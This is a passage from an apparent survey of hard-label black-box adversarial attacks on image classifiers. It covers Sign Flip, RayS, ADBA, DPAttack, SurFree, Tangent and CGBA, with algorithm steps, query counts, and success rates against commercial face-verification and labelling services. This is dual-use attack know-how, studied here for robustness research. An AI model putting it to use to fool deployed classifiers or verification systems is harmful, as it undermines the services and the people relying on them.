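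HopSkipJumpAttack doesn't seem to have been at a disadvantage in this test. In its own paper, its median targeted distance on CIFAR-10 after 5,000 queries was 0.028, just inside the budget used here. That fits its results in the table, where it succeeded on about 43% of the images within 3,197 queries and 86.9% within 10,000.

The low query limit put Sign-OPT at a disadvantage, because each of its gradient estimates takes 200 queries and the limit allowed fewer than ten. *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks* (2021) notes that Sign-OPT may also use several hundred queries to find a starting point. In the targeted test, Sign-OPT had a starting point and five times as many queries, but its success rate was still only 21.5%.

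### Results on ImageNet

The ImageNet tests used the same l∞ budget, 0.031, which is stricter than the 0.05 common in black-box papers. The group attacked four undefended networks. Untargeted attacks used 1,000 images and up to 20,000 queries per image. Targeted attacks used 200 images, up to 100,000 queries per image, and randomly chosen target classes. The table gives success rates.

| Attack | Goal | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | Inception v3 |
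|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Untargeted | 55.5% | 63.7% | 57.4% | 45.3% |
| Sign-OPT | Untargeted | 31.8% | 39.0% | 35.7% | 25.0% |
| Evolutionary | Untargeted | 65.7% | 70.0% | 70.6% | 59.4% |
| Sign Flip, full resolution | Untargeted | 96.9% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 91.1% |
| Sign Flip, lower resolution | Untargeted | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| Boundary | Targeted | 11.4% | 17.1% | 12.8% | 3.4% |
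| Sign-OPT | Targeted | 2.7% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Evolutionary | Targeted | 9.6% | 8.5% | 12.2% | 4.3% |
| Sign Flip, full resolution | Targeted | 98.6% | 98.5% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| Sign Flip, lower resolution | Targeted | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 95.8% |

HopSkipJumpAttack came much closer than these other methods on three of the four networks. In targeted attacks, the other methods failed on more than 80% of the images for every network.

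In some targeted tests, the evolutionary attack has a lower median query count than the Sign Flip Attack only because it succeeded on so few images. On Inception v3, its median was 15,362 queries, compared with 32,210 for the Sign Flip Attack. But on the 4.3% of images where the evolutionary attack succeeded, the Sign Flip Attack's median was 5,604.

The lower resolution changed the success rates by less than two percentage points in every test. Its main effect was on the median number of queries:

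| Goal | Resolution | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Full | 1,570 | 820 | 1,652 | 2,134 |
| Untargeted | Lower | 1,288 | 636 | 1,200 | 2,602 |
| Targeted | Full | 26,208 | 21,076 | 25,824 | 38,056 |
| Targeted | Lower | 19,380 | 15,008 | 17,762 | 32,210 |

Lower resolution cut the median by 15–31% in seven of the eight comparisons, but raised it by 22% in untargeted attacks on Inception v3. The attack already works well without this reduction in resolution.

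ImageNet images have 49 times as many pixel values as CIFAR-10 images, but the number of queries grew more slowly. At full resolution, the median number of queries for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 was about six times the CIFAR-10 figure, and the median for targeted attacks was 21 times as high. The networks and classes also differ, so these ratios don't isolate the effect of image size. But they show that the attack doesn't need to test every sign separately. Untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 usually succeeded with about one query for every hundred pixel values.

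### What the l2 attacks were up against

The Boundary Attack and the evolutionary attack had no l∞ versions, so Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran the originals, which reduce the l2 distance. An attack still counted as successful only if it brought the largest change to any pixel value down to 0.031.

If the two attacks' perturbations are roughly Gaussian, the CIFAR-10 budget was about as strict for them as the usual l2 budget. On ImageNet, they had to reduce the l2 length of their perturbations to about 2.6, roughly half the usual budget of 5, so the test was unusually strict even by l2 standards.

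The HopSkipJumpAttack paper reports a median l∞ distance of 0.030 for the Boundary Attack after the same number of queries, which implies that slightly more than half of its attacks would have met a budget of 0.031. This agrees well with the 55.5% success rate that Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured on ResNet-50, so their low score is probably a fair measure of the original attack. It doesn't measure how well a random walk would do if it clipped its largest changes, a simple adaptation that could have closed part of the gap.

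The choice of norm can also reverse the order of the weaker attacks. Sign-OPT did better than both random walks after more than 5,000 queries in the l2 tests in *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks*, but worse than both on every network in the l∞ tests on ImageNet. So the comparison with HopSkipJumpAttack on CIFAR-10 is a better guide to what sign flips add than the much larger gaps between the Sign Flip Attack and the two random walks.

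### Commercial services and later tests

With an l∞ budget of 16/255 and 5,000 queries, the Sign Flip Attack succeeded on 9 of 10 pairs of photographs on Tencent's face-verification service, while HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 2. In one example on Tencent's food-recognition service, it reduced the l∞ distance from 0.933 to 0.031 in 9,416 queries. The Sign Flip Attack also beat other hard-label attacks on nearly all the defended models in the paper.

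Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) later tested the attack in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, using undefended CIFAR-10 networks that take images enlarged to 224×224 pixels. It reduced accuracy from 97.7% to 20.5% on a ResNet-50 and from 96.3% to 6.4% on a VGG19, success rates of about 79% and 93%. The ResNet-50 rate is well below the 95.4% in the original paper, but the enlarged images have 49 times as many values to search.

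Nguyen and colleagues also found that both networks kept an accuracy of about 86% under attack when they added random noise to the input at each query. The Sign Flip Attack accepts or rejects each change based on a single label, so an unreliable label can make it keep a bad change or discard a good one.

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reported a much lower success rate in a stricter test on ImageNet, which allowed only 1,000 queries and halved the original l∞ budget to 4/255. The test kept the original starting values for the noise and flip probability, and the lower resolution. On 5,000 images and an undefended ResNet-50, the attack succeeded at most 40% of the time. This is consistent with the original result. Chen, Zhang and colleagues reported a median of 1,288 queries on ResNet-50, so even with twice the l∞ budget, their attack had succeeded on fewer than half of the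 images after 1,000 queries.

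## 2020–2026: searching over sign vectors, from RayS to DPAttack

Chen and Gu presented RayS (Ray Searching attack) in August 2020, the same month as the Sign Flip Attack. RayS also searches for the best corner of the l∞ cube, but it flips blocks of signs in a fixed order instead of a few random signs, and it remeasures the boundary distance after every improvement. Two later attacks, ADBA and DPAttack, keep the block search but need fewer queries.

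### How RayS works

RayS minimises the boundary distance g over sign vectors only. Chen and Gu define g as an l2 length, as Opt does, but the l2 length of any multiple of a sign vector is √d times its l∞ norm. The sign vector with the smallest l2 distance to the boundary therefore also has the smallest l∞ distance, so RayS avoids the mismatch between the two norms that hurt Opt.

The simplest version of the attack flips one sign at a time:

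1. Start with the direction in which every entry is +1, and find the boundary distance r along it with a binary search. This direction brightens every pixel value until the image is completely white, and a white image almost always gets a wrong label.
2. Flip the next sign and submit one image at distance r in the new direction.
3. If the model returns the original label, the boundary is further away than r in that direction, so undo the flip.
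4. If the model returns a wrong label, run a binary search between 0 and r. Keep the flip if the new distance is smaller.

RayS uses one query to test a sign flip that makes things worse and about eleven for one that helps. Sign-OPT makes the same one-query test but collects 200 answers to estimate a gradient before it moves, while RayS acts on each answer immediately.

The four-pixel example from the discussion of l∞ distance illustrates the search. Its weights are w = (3, −1, 2, −2), and the label changes once w · δ reaches 0.4.

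| Direction tested | w · d | Boundary distance (l∞) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, +, +, + | 2 | 0.2 | Start |
| −, +, +, + | −4 | never reached | Undo |
| +, −, +, + | 4 | 0.1 | Keep |
| +, −, −, + | 0 | never reached | Undo |
| +, −, +, − | 8 | 0.05 | Keep |

The distance falls from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.05, which is the smallest possible. The attack needs four one-query checks and three binary searches, including the initial one.

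Chen and Gu prove that, with enough queries, this version ends at a local optimum, a direction that flipping any single sign can't improve. If the boundary is flat, that direction is also the best overall, but if it is curved, flipping two signs together might still improve it.

### Blocks instead of single signs

Testing the signs one at a time takes too many queries on ImageNet, so the version that Chen and Gu used in all their experiments flips blocks of consecutive signs. It first flips the whole vector, then each half, then each quarter, halving the block size after every complete pass. If the image is stored row by row, the blocks form horizontal strips within one colour channel, unlike the squares of Square Attack.

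On a flat boundary, RayS keeps a flip if the block's current signs, on balance, move the image away from the boundary. After a complete pass, every entry in a block therefore has the same sign, which is the sign of the block's total weight. The resulting direction is a coarse version of sign(w), and each pass doubles its resolution.

A direction with one sign per block can have the full effect of the best corner if all the weights in each block have the same sign. If the weights are independent Gaussian draws, it has only 1/√n of that effect, where n is the number of values in each block. The four-pixel example is a bad case for blocks because its signs alternate. Flipping the first half makes the direction useless, and flipping the second half changes nothing because the weights 2 and −2 cancel, so all the progress comes from flipping single signs.

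The search seems to be much easier on photographs than it would be with independent weights. In the test on ResNet-50 described below, half of the successful attacks finished within 296 queries. The passes down to 128 blocks need 255 checks before any binary searches, so a typical attack ended with blocks of about 1,176 values or more, or at least about five rows of one colour channel. With independent weights, such blocks would give only 3% of the best effect.

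On ImageNet, RayS can't complete a pass with blocks smaller than about 37 values, even with the full 10,000 queries, so the local-optimum theorem doesn't apply to its results there.

Chen and Gu point out that the attack has no step size or similar parameter to tune, although the binary search needs a tolerance. The attack also makes no random choices, so it always gives the same result for the same image and model.

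### RayS on undefended networks

Chen and Gu attacked 1,000 correctly classified images per network, with up to 10,000 queries each. The table gives untargeted success rates, with the median number of queries for successful attacks in brackets.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | ResNet-50, ε = 0.05 | Inception v3, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 100% (47) | 99.8% (344) | 99.8% (296) | 98.9% (370) |
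| HopSkipJumpAttack | 91.2% (154) | 99.7% (714) | 19.9% (183) | 23.7% (362) |
| Sign-OPT | 62.8% (3,188) | 60.1% (1,649) | 36.0% (2,434) | 39.9% (1,625) |
| Opt | 20.9% (2,617) | 31.0% (1,531) | 14.2% (656) | 21.9% (1,674) |

In all four tests, RayS's success rate came within about one percentage point of white-box PGD's 100%. For untargeted attacks on undefended networks, RayS nearly closed the gap that Opt and Sign-OPT had left.

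CIFAR-10 gives the cleanest comparison of speed, because RayS and HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on nearly the same share of images. RayS's median query count was less than half of HopSkipJumpAttack's, but its mean was only 22% lower, at 793 queries against 1,022. RayS's mean was more than twice its median, so a minority of images needed far more queries than the rest. HopSkipJumpAttack's ImageNet results are weaker evidence, since they conflict with the results in its own paper.

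*Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, describes RayS as more successful than PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The figures for undefended networks don't support this claim, since PGD's success rate was 100% on both datasets. RayS did beat PGD on some defended CIFAR-10 networks.

Chen and Gu never tested RayS without its restriction to signs, its one-query check or its blocks, so their experiments don't show how much each part contributes to its success. *Hard-label Manifolds* (2021) partly answers this for CIFAR-10, where restricting RayS to fewer search dimensions had little effect on the number of queries it needed. The paper attributes this to RayS estimating no gradient and to its blocks already adapting their size during the search. By contrast, restricting GeoDA's noise to smooth patterns had cut its l∞ distance on ImageNet by about two thirds. RayS apparently gets much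 of that benefit from its blocks.

### ADBA: comparing directions without measuring them

RayS uses about ten queries on every binary search. Early in an attack this precision is wasteful, because the distance is still far outside the budget and the next good flip will change it anyway. *ADBA* (Approximation Decision Boundary Approach; Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the binary search with a comparison.

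ADBA uses the same shrinking blocks and starts from the same all-ones direction, but it handles two neighbouring blocks at a time. Flipping one block gives candidate A, and flipping the other gives candidate B. The attack submits both at the current distance r, which starts at 1:

- If both images keep the original label, it discards both candidates.
- If only one image gets a wrong label, it adopts that candidate and leaves r unchanged.
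- If both get a wrong label, it tries both at r/2. It goes lower if both still succeed and higher if both fail, halving the interval each time. As soon as exactly one succeeds, it adopts that candidate and makes the distance of that test the new r.

If the interval becomes tiny before the candidates separate, the attack treats them as equally good and takes the first.

ADBA saves many queries when at least one flip helps. If only one does, ADBA chooses it after two queries, whereas RayS would need about twelve. If both flips fail, ADBA saves nothing, because RayS also rejects each with a single query. If both help, ADBA keeps only the better one, while RayS could keep both.

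Another weakness is that r is only an upper bound on the distance of the current direction. On the four-pixel example, ignoring the limits on pixel values, ADBA finds the best direction after just six queries. But in each comparison exactly one of the two candidates succeeded, so r is still 1 although the true distance is 0.05. Suppose the attack now tries to flip the first and second signs again. Both flips are harmful, but both candidates still succeed at distances of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. At 0.125 only the second candidate succeeds, so ADBA adopts it. This lowers r from 1 to 0.125 even though the true distance has grown from 0.05 to 0.067.

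Wang and colleagues knew that a new direction might be worse than the one it replaced, but in preliminary experiments, checking for this doubled the number of queries and brought very little improvement. The example exaggerates the problem because it has only four signs, so the attack runs out of useful flips almost immediately.

### Where to test the two candidates

A variant called ADBA-md chooses the test distance more carefully. Let a be the probability that a candidate's boundary lies within the test distance. If the two candidates are independent, exactly one of them succeeds with probability

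2a(1 − a).

This is largest at a = ½, where it equals ½, so the best test distance is the median of the candidates' boundary distances. If the attack uses the median of the remaining interval each time, it needs two tests on average. Each test takes two queries, so the attack uses four queries on average.

Wang and colleagues measured how boundary distances are distributed below r and fitted a curve to them. Most candidates that improve on r do so only slightly, so the median lies well above the midpoint, at about 73% of r on the fitted curve. By the same curve, a first test at half of r would separate the candidates only about 35% of the time.

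ADBA-md averaged between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per pair on six ImageNet networks. The ADBA paper treats this as confirmation of its predicted four, but the averages don't test that prediction directly. The prediction covers only pairs in which both candidates succeed at r, and it excludes the two queries the attack uses to find that out. Such pairs should take six queries in total and all others two, so the measured averages would fit if 36–47% of pairs took six.

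The higher test distance also makes r fall less each time. On ResNet-50, ADBA-md used 24% fewer queries per pair than plain ADBA but needed 17% more pairs, so it used 11% fewer queries overall.

The main tests used 1,000 images per network, an l∞ budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The table again gives success rates, with the median number of queries in brackets.

| Network | RayS | ADBA | ADBA-md |
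|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 100% (295) | 100% (119) | 100% (115) |
| ResNet-50 | 98.8% (721) | 99.1% (332) | 99.5% (273) |
| Inception v3 | 98.8% (339) | 99.8% (149) | 99.8% (148) |
| ViT-B/32 | 98.8% (414) | 98.9% (202) | 99.7% (188) |
| DenseNet-161 | 99.1% (358) | 99.2% (158) | 99.7% (149) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 99.8% (321) | 99.7% (132) | 99.8% (132) |

The success rates are nearly equal, so the query counts can be compared directly. ADBA cut the median query count by more than half on every network. RayS and ADBA search through the same blocks from the same starting point, so most of this reduction must come from not measuring exact distances. With only 1,000 queries, both versions of ADBA succeeded on about 90% of images and RayS on about 80%.

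In the same tests, success rates ranged from 17.6% to 42.5% for Sign-OPT and from 9.2% to 25.1% for Opt. These results, from a different group and on newer networks, agree with Chen and Gu's finding that RayS far outperformed both.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, RayS needed a median of 721 queries on ResNet-50, compared with 296 in its own paper. They used the latest published weights for each network, so the two groups probably attacked different versions of ResNet-50. Query counts from separate papers can differ by a factor of two or more for such reasons, even when the network has the same name.

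### How close sign search gets to the gradient

RayS and ADBA were published without a proof of how quickly they find a good direction. Liu and colleagues set out to provide one before building their own attack, DPAttack. They take the sign of the loss gradient, the direction FGSM uses, as the ideal and study how close a search over signs gets to it.

Their first theorem concerns blind sampling. Draw m sign vectors independently and at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, at least one of them has a cosine of ζ or more with the gradient, provided that

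m ≥ ln(1/δ) · e^(Cdζ²),

where d is the number of pixel values and C is an unspecified constant of at least 1. With C = 1, this gives the earlier figure of 1.5 × 10¹³ draws for an even chance of a cosine of 0.1 on CIFAR-10.

That figure is so high because the proof loses a factor of ½ in the exponent. With the ½ restored and C still 1, the formula gives about 3 million draws, which is too few. The proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which gives an upper bound on the probability of a good draw, but a guarantee needs a lower bound. The constant C covers the difference, but the theorem doesn't specify how large C must be.

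Liu and colleagues present this as a result about the one-sign-at-a-time version of RayS, but the theorem doesn't describe how that attack performs, because the attack builds on every flip that has worked instead of drawing vectors without using earlier results. On a flat boundary with Gaussian weights, it would reach a cosine of 0.1 after testing about 385 signs. Roughly half of those flips would succeed and need a binary search, so the total would be around 2,300 queries.

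The second theorem deals with the block version. If d* is the final direction and ∇L the gradient of the loss, then

sign(∇L) · d* ≥ (‖∇L‖1 / G) · (1 − ϖ).

The left side is the number of correct signs minus the number of wrong ones. G is an upper bound on the absolute value of any gradient entry. ϖ is the sum of the selection errors from all the passes, divided by ‖∇L‖1. A block's value is the sum of the absolute gradient entries in it, and a selection error is the value of the best available block minus the value of the block RayS picks.

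The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth enough for a linear approximation, that flipping a block changes the loss only in proportion to the block's size, that the boundary is locally flat, and that the selection errors are small. Under these conditions, the block search ends up with more correct signs than wrong ones.

Even without selection errors, the guarantee is modest. Dividing both sides by the number of pixel values gives the match rate, and the bound becomes the average size of a gradient entry divided by the largest. For a Gaussian gradient on ImageNet this is about 0.17, so at least 59% of the signs are right. That may well be enough to fool an undefended network, but it is far from recovering all the signs. A gradient with a few very large entries would weaken the bound further.

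The proof depends mainly on the assumption about selection errors, which is doubtful. RayS can't observe a block's value, the sum of its absolute entries. A flip shows only whether the block's current signs help or hurt in total, and large entries can cancel. In the four-pixel example, the weights 2 and −2 form a block with a value of 4, yet flipping that block has no effect. The proof shows that a block's value limits how much the loss can change, but then treats the change as if it grew with that value, which doesn't follow.

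Liu and colleagues' direct measurement is more convincing than the theorem. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the cosine between RayS's current direction and the gradient's sign rose as RayS used more queries.

### DPAttack: a start from the image's own frequencies

The all-ones direction is a poor place to start, since it only makes the image brighter. DPAttack replaces it with a patterned direction that it computes from the image without a single query:

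1. Divide the image into small squares, for example 8×8 pixels, and apply a discrete cosine transform to each. This writes the square as a sum of wave patterns, from smooth to fine.
2. For each wave pattern, calculate how much its strength varies from square to square.
3. Draw random strengths with the same variances and convert them back into pixel values.
4. Keep only the signs.

In photographs, smooth patterns vary more than fine ones, so the resulting signs form patches instead of pixel-by-pixel noise.

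On ResNet-50, Liu and colleagues measured how far along each starting direction the label first changed. The median l∞ distance was 0.533 for RayS's start, 0.318 for uniform random noise and only 0.069 for the frequency-based start, which is already close to the usual budget of 0.05. They list 0.339 for ADBA's start, although ADBA and RayS both begin with the all-ones direction, so they may have measured the two at different points.

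Their explanation is that networks are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in ordinary images. They also prove that the start should match the gradient's sign better than chance if those variances reflect the network's sensitivity well enough. The evidence is good on ViT-B/32, where the correlation between variance and sensitivity is 0.81 for brightness and about 0.9 for the two colour channels. On ResNet-50 it is also above 0.9 for the colour channels, but it is indistinguishable from zero (0.03) for brightness, the channel to which the networks are most sensitive. This explanation therefore doesn't account for why the start clearly works on ResNet-50.

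The best square size varies between networks. One version of DPAttack uses the fixed size with the highest average success rate. The other chooses a size for each image, which takes about 15 queries on undefended networks. The attack then compares the frequency-based direction with one made from randomly coloured squares, and starts from whichever meets the boundary sooner.

### Flipping runs of equal signs

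Fixed blocks would cut through the patches in the new start, so DPAttack works with runs, which are unbroken stretches of equal signs in the starting direction. On ImageNet, it never splits a run. An image there has about 20,000, 11,000 or 6,000 runs, depending on the size of the squares, instead of 150,528 separate values. The attack combines the runs into large groups, flips whole groups, and then divides them into smaller ones, much as RayS divides its blocks. Like ADBA, it compares candidates in pairs, but it also remembers a candidate that succeeded alone and compares it with later ones.

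Liu and colleagues prove that flipping runs matches the gradient's sign at least as well as flipping fixed blocks after the same number of queries. They also show that flipping runs needs fewer queries if each region where the gradient's sign is uniform overlaps only a few runs. Both results assume that the gradient's sign is constant over regions, and that the starting sign vector is right more often than wrong within them.

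Their own measurements don't fit the first assumption well. Among the largest 2% of gradient entries, the average region of constant sign was about one pixel value long in convolutional networks and two in vision transformers. Runs contain about 7 to 25 values on average, so flipping a whole run can't correct signs that change from one value to the next. The theorems therefore don't establish whether runs help, which has to be tested by experiment.

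In an ablation on ViT-B/32 with 500 queries, ADBA's search succeeded on 75.5% of images when it started from the all-ones vector and on 77.0% when it started from DPAttack's frequency-based vector. Adding the search over runs to DPAttack's start raised the success rate to 85.5%. At 50 and 100 queries, removing the search over runs lowered the success rate by at most half a percentage point. The frequency-based start therefore explains most of DPAttack's lead in very short attacks, and the search over runs matters after a few hundred queries.

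### DPAttack's results at small query limits

The main test used 200 ImageNet images, an undefended ResNet-50 and a budget of 0.05. The table includes the version of DPAttack that chooses its square size for each image, and TtBA, a 2025 attack that estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

| Query limit | RayS | ADBA | TtBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 0.0% | 55.0% |
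| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 7.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 19.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 32.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 67.5% | 100% |

At 100 queries, DPAttack's lead over ADBA is far too large to be chance. At 500 queries, a difference of 4.5 points on 200 images could easily be chance. By 5,000 queries, all three sign-based attacks succeed on every image, while TtBA still fails on about a third of them.

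The pattern was similar on other networks. With 50 queries, DPAttack beat ADBA on all six of the further ImageNet models, for example by 65.0% to 20.5% on RegNet. With 500 queries, it led on four and trailed on two, including ConvNeXt, where it reached 68.0% to ADBA's 72.5%. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and the same budget of 0.05, it led by 51.0% to 32.5% after 100 queries but trailed by 92.0% to 93.0% after 500. Liu and colleagues describe their attack as consistently better, which is true for very small query limits but not for larger ones.

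A budget of 0.05 is large for an undefended ImageNet network. The fixed-size version of DPAttack fooled ResNet-50 on 20.5% of images within five queries and on 37.0% within ten, which is too few queries for any real search. At this budget, the good attacks have similar success rates after several thousand queries, so only the number of queries they need distinguishes them.

Attacking a larger model took many more queries. Liu and colleagues attacked a version of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, using photographs of everyday objects at 336×336 pixels. After 1,000 queries, RayS had succeeded on 51.0% of images, ADBA on 61.0% and DPAttack on 78.5%. RayS passed 90% only with a limit of 15,000 queries. On four commercial image-labelling services, again with a budget of 0.05, DPAttack succeeded on 75–100% of images and ADBA on 33–83%.

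All of these results are for untargeted attacks. RayS starts from a white image, which a classifier will rarely assign to the target class. Liu and colleagues say that their frequency-based start has a similar limitation, because it copies how strong the wave patterns are but not how they line up, and so does little to steer an image towards a chosen class. The main evidence for targeted attacks over signs still comes from the Sign Flip Attack, which succeeded on more than 95% of ImageNet images but typically needed 15,000 queries or more.

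## 2020–2026: l2 geometry, smaller search spaces and surrogate models

While RayS and its successors searched over signs, other groups kept working on l2 distance and found three more ways to save queries. They used the geometry of a flat boundary to gain more from each step, searched spaces with far fewer dimensions than the image, or used information from a surrogate model. Few of them tested their attacks under l∞, so for most of these ideas we have to infer from the method whether it would help with an l∞ budget.

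### A step along a circle

HopSkipJumpAttack makes no progress while it uses queries to estimate a gradient. *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2021) therefore drops gradient estimates and uses those queries to try more directions.

Suppose a boundary point B is at distance 10 from the original image O. Any direction perpendicular to the line OB defines a plane with it, and a flat boundary crosses this plane in a straight line through B. Suppose N, the point on that line nearest to O, is at distance 8 from O. The shortest path from a point to a line meets the line at a right angle, so the triangle ONB has a right angle at N, and N is 6 from B.

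The attacker knows O and B but not N. Because the angle ONB is a right angle, N lies on the circle with diameter OB. The classifier mislabels points on the arc from B to N, which are beyond the boundary, and gives points on the arc from N to O the original label. A binary search along the arc therefore finds N without estimating the boundary's slope.

If r is the length of OB, u the unit vector from O towards B, and v the unit vector in the chosen direction, the attack tests the points

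x + r cos θ · (u cos θ + v sin θ).

Each point lies at distance r cos θ from the original image. In the example, the label changes at about 37 degrees, where the distance is 8.

SurFree chooses v at random, so it must try both halves of the circle. It starts with angles of 30, −30, 20, −20, 10 and −10 degrees and discards the direction if none produces a wrong label. Maho and colleagues prove that, on a flat boundary, searching a full set of perpendicular directions leads to the nearest boundary point.

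On 350 ImageNet images classified by a ResNet-18, SurFree's mean l2 distance from the original image was 17.4 after 100 queries, 10.2 after 1,000 and 2.7 after 10,000. With 500 queries, it got within a distance of 10 on 44% of images, compared with 25% for GeoDA and 13% for HopSkipJumpAttack. Its random directions, which it builds from wave patterns in 8×8 squares, favouring the smoother ones, contributed a lot to these results. With independent noise instead, the distance after 1,000 queries was 17.2 rather than 10.2.

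### Why the circle is specific to l2

The construction needs Euclidean distance, because only then does the shortest path to a line meet it at a right angle. Suppose the image has just two pixel values, with O at (0, 0), B at (10, 0) and N at (6.4, 4.8). The l∞ norm of N is 6.4, its largest pixel change. The point with the smallest l∞ norm on the boundary line through B and N is (5.71, 5.71), which lies outside the circle, so the search never tests it.

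In an image with only two pixel values, the nearest boundary point in l∞ lies on a diagonal through the original wherever B is, unless the boundary is parallel to an axis. The sign vectors, which point along these diagonals, are therefore the l∞ counterpart of the circle. In a larger image, a plane through the original and a boundary point usually contains no sign vector.

SurFree would still reduce the l∞ distance. If u and v both look like Gaussian noise, every mixture of them has nearly the same ratio of largest change to l2 length, so the l2 and l∞ distances shrink together. But the pixel changes keep their Gaussian distribution, which is poorly suited to l∞.

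### Tangents

*Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2021) introduces the Tangent Attack, which keeps HopSkipJumpAttack's gradient estimate but changes the jump that follows it. HopSkipJumpAttack jumps from B along the estimated normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and then returns towards O in a straight line. In the example, after a jump of length 5 along the exact normal, the image returns to the boundary at a distance of 8.8.

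The Tangent Attack considers the hemisphere of points at distance 5 from B on the far side of the boundary. The line from O that reaches this hemisphere and crosses the boundary nearest to N is tangent to the hemisphere, in the plane that contains O, B and the normal. The attack jumps to the point of contact, then follows the line back to the boundary, where the image is 8.06 from O, close to the minimum of 8. If the point of contact doesn't have a suitable label, the attack halves the radius. A second version replaces the hemisphere with half an ellipsoid to allow for curved boundaries.

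The group tested 1,000 images per dataset. The table gives mean l2 distances for Inception v3 on ImageNet and a wide residual network on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, untargeted | HopSkipJumpAttack | 57.3 | 15.5 | 7.97 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Tangent | 52.5 | 15.0 | 7.79 |
| ImageNet, targeted | HopSkipJumpAttack | 95.3 | 52.5 | 30.4 |
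| ImageNet, targeted | Tangent | 80.3 | 42.1 | 25.6 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Tangent | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | HopSkipJumpAttack | 2.60 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Tangent | 2.56 | 0.52 | 0.35 |

The tangent clearly helped only in targeted attacks on ImageNet. Ma, Guo and colleagues write that their attack also supports l∞, but their theorem and results are for l2. The advantage on ImageNet did not carry over to l∞ limits when *GuidedRay* later compared the Tangent Attack with HopSkipJumpAttack in targeted attacks with 5,000 queries. The Tangent Attack succeeded on 51.0% of CIFAR-10 images and 33.3% of ImageNet images, compared with 51.8% and 35.5% for HopSkipJumpAttack.

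### CGBA: a circle through the estimated normal

Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023) combined the two ideas in *CGBA*, which searches along a semicircle, as SurFree does, but in the plane that contains the current direction and the estimated normal. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) identifies this choice of plane as the difference between the two attacks.

On a flat boundary, we can calculate what an estimate contributes. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the current direction and the true normal, so that the distance to the boundary is the smallest possible distance divided by c. Let ρ be the cosine between the estimate and the true normal. If both are small and their errors are independent, the best direction in the plane has a cosine of about

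√(c² + ρ²).

With c = ρ = 0.1, the cosine rises to 0.14 and the distance falls by 29%. The binary search along the semicircle finds this mixture, so the attacker doesn't need to know how reliable the estimate is.

A random direction adds 1/d to c² on average, and SurFree needs several queries to use it. Each probe in a gradient estimate adds about 0.64/d but takes only one query. Gradient estimates are therefore worth the queries on a flat boundary if the attack combines them well, although Maho and colleagues supposed otherwise.

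TtBA (2025) also takes a weighted sum of the current direction and the estimated normal. Such mixtures lose their advantage under l∞ because they move the perturbation away from the corners of the cube, which is consistent with TtBA's low l∞ success rates compared with RayS and ADBA.

Reza and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 images per network. The table gives median l2 distances for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 (ImageNet) and PreActResNet-18 (CIFAR-10).

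| Attack | ImageNet: 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 | CIFAR-10: 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 13.4 | 3.76 | 1.79 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.140 |
| Tangent | 14.0 | 3.77 | 1.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.144 |
| GeoDA | 8.41 | 3.54 | 2.20 | 2.41 | 1.53 | 1.12 |
| SurFree | 8.44 | 2.65 | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.140 |
| CGBA | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.135 |

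CGBA's lead was large on ImageNet and small on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, CGBA drew its noise from low-frequency patterns with a sixteenth of the image's dimensions, while HopSkipJumpAttack and the Tangent Attack searched the full space. On CIFAR-10, every attack searched the full space, and after 5,000 queries CGBA's distance was only 9% below HopSkipJumpAttack's.

A further test on 100 ImageNet images helps separate the effect of the semicircle from that of the smaller search space. CGBA's median perturbation after 5,000 queries was 2.07 when it kept 56% of the dimensions and 1.49 when it kept about 6%. Both the semicircle and the smaller space seem to have helped.

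For targeted attacks, Reza and colleagues developed a variant, CGBA-H. It searches the semicircle for a point that still has the target label, starting halfway between the current direction and the estimated normal, and then moves straight towards the original image. On ResNet-50, its median distance was 21.8 after 5,000 queries and 4.03 after 20,000, compared with 34.6 and 7.99 for HopSkipJumpAttack. On CIFAR-10, the two medians were again close, at 0.39 and 0.42 after 5,000 queries.

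The variant is based on their observation that the boundary curves more sharply around a target class. They examined only five images and five pairs of images. Ma, Guo and colleagues had assumed instead that the boundary is smoother in targeted attacks.

### Bayesian optimisation in a small space

Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, reduced the search much further, to at most a few hundred dimensions per colour channel. They used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts a value for each untested perturbation and estimates how uncertain that value is. The attack then queries the perturbation with the largest expected improvement.

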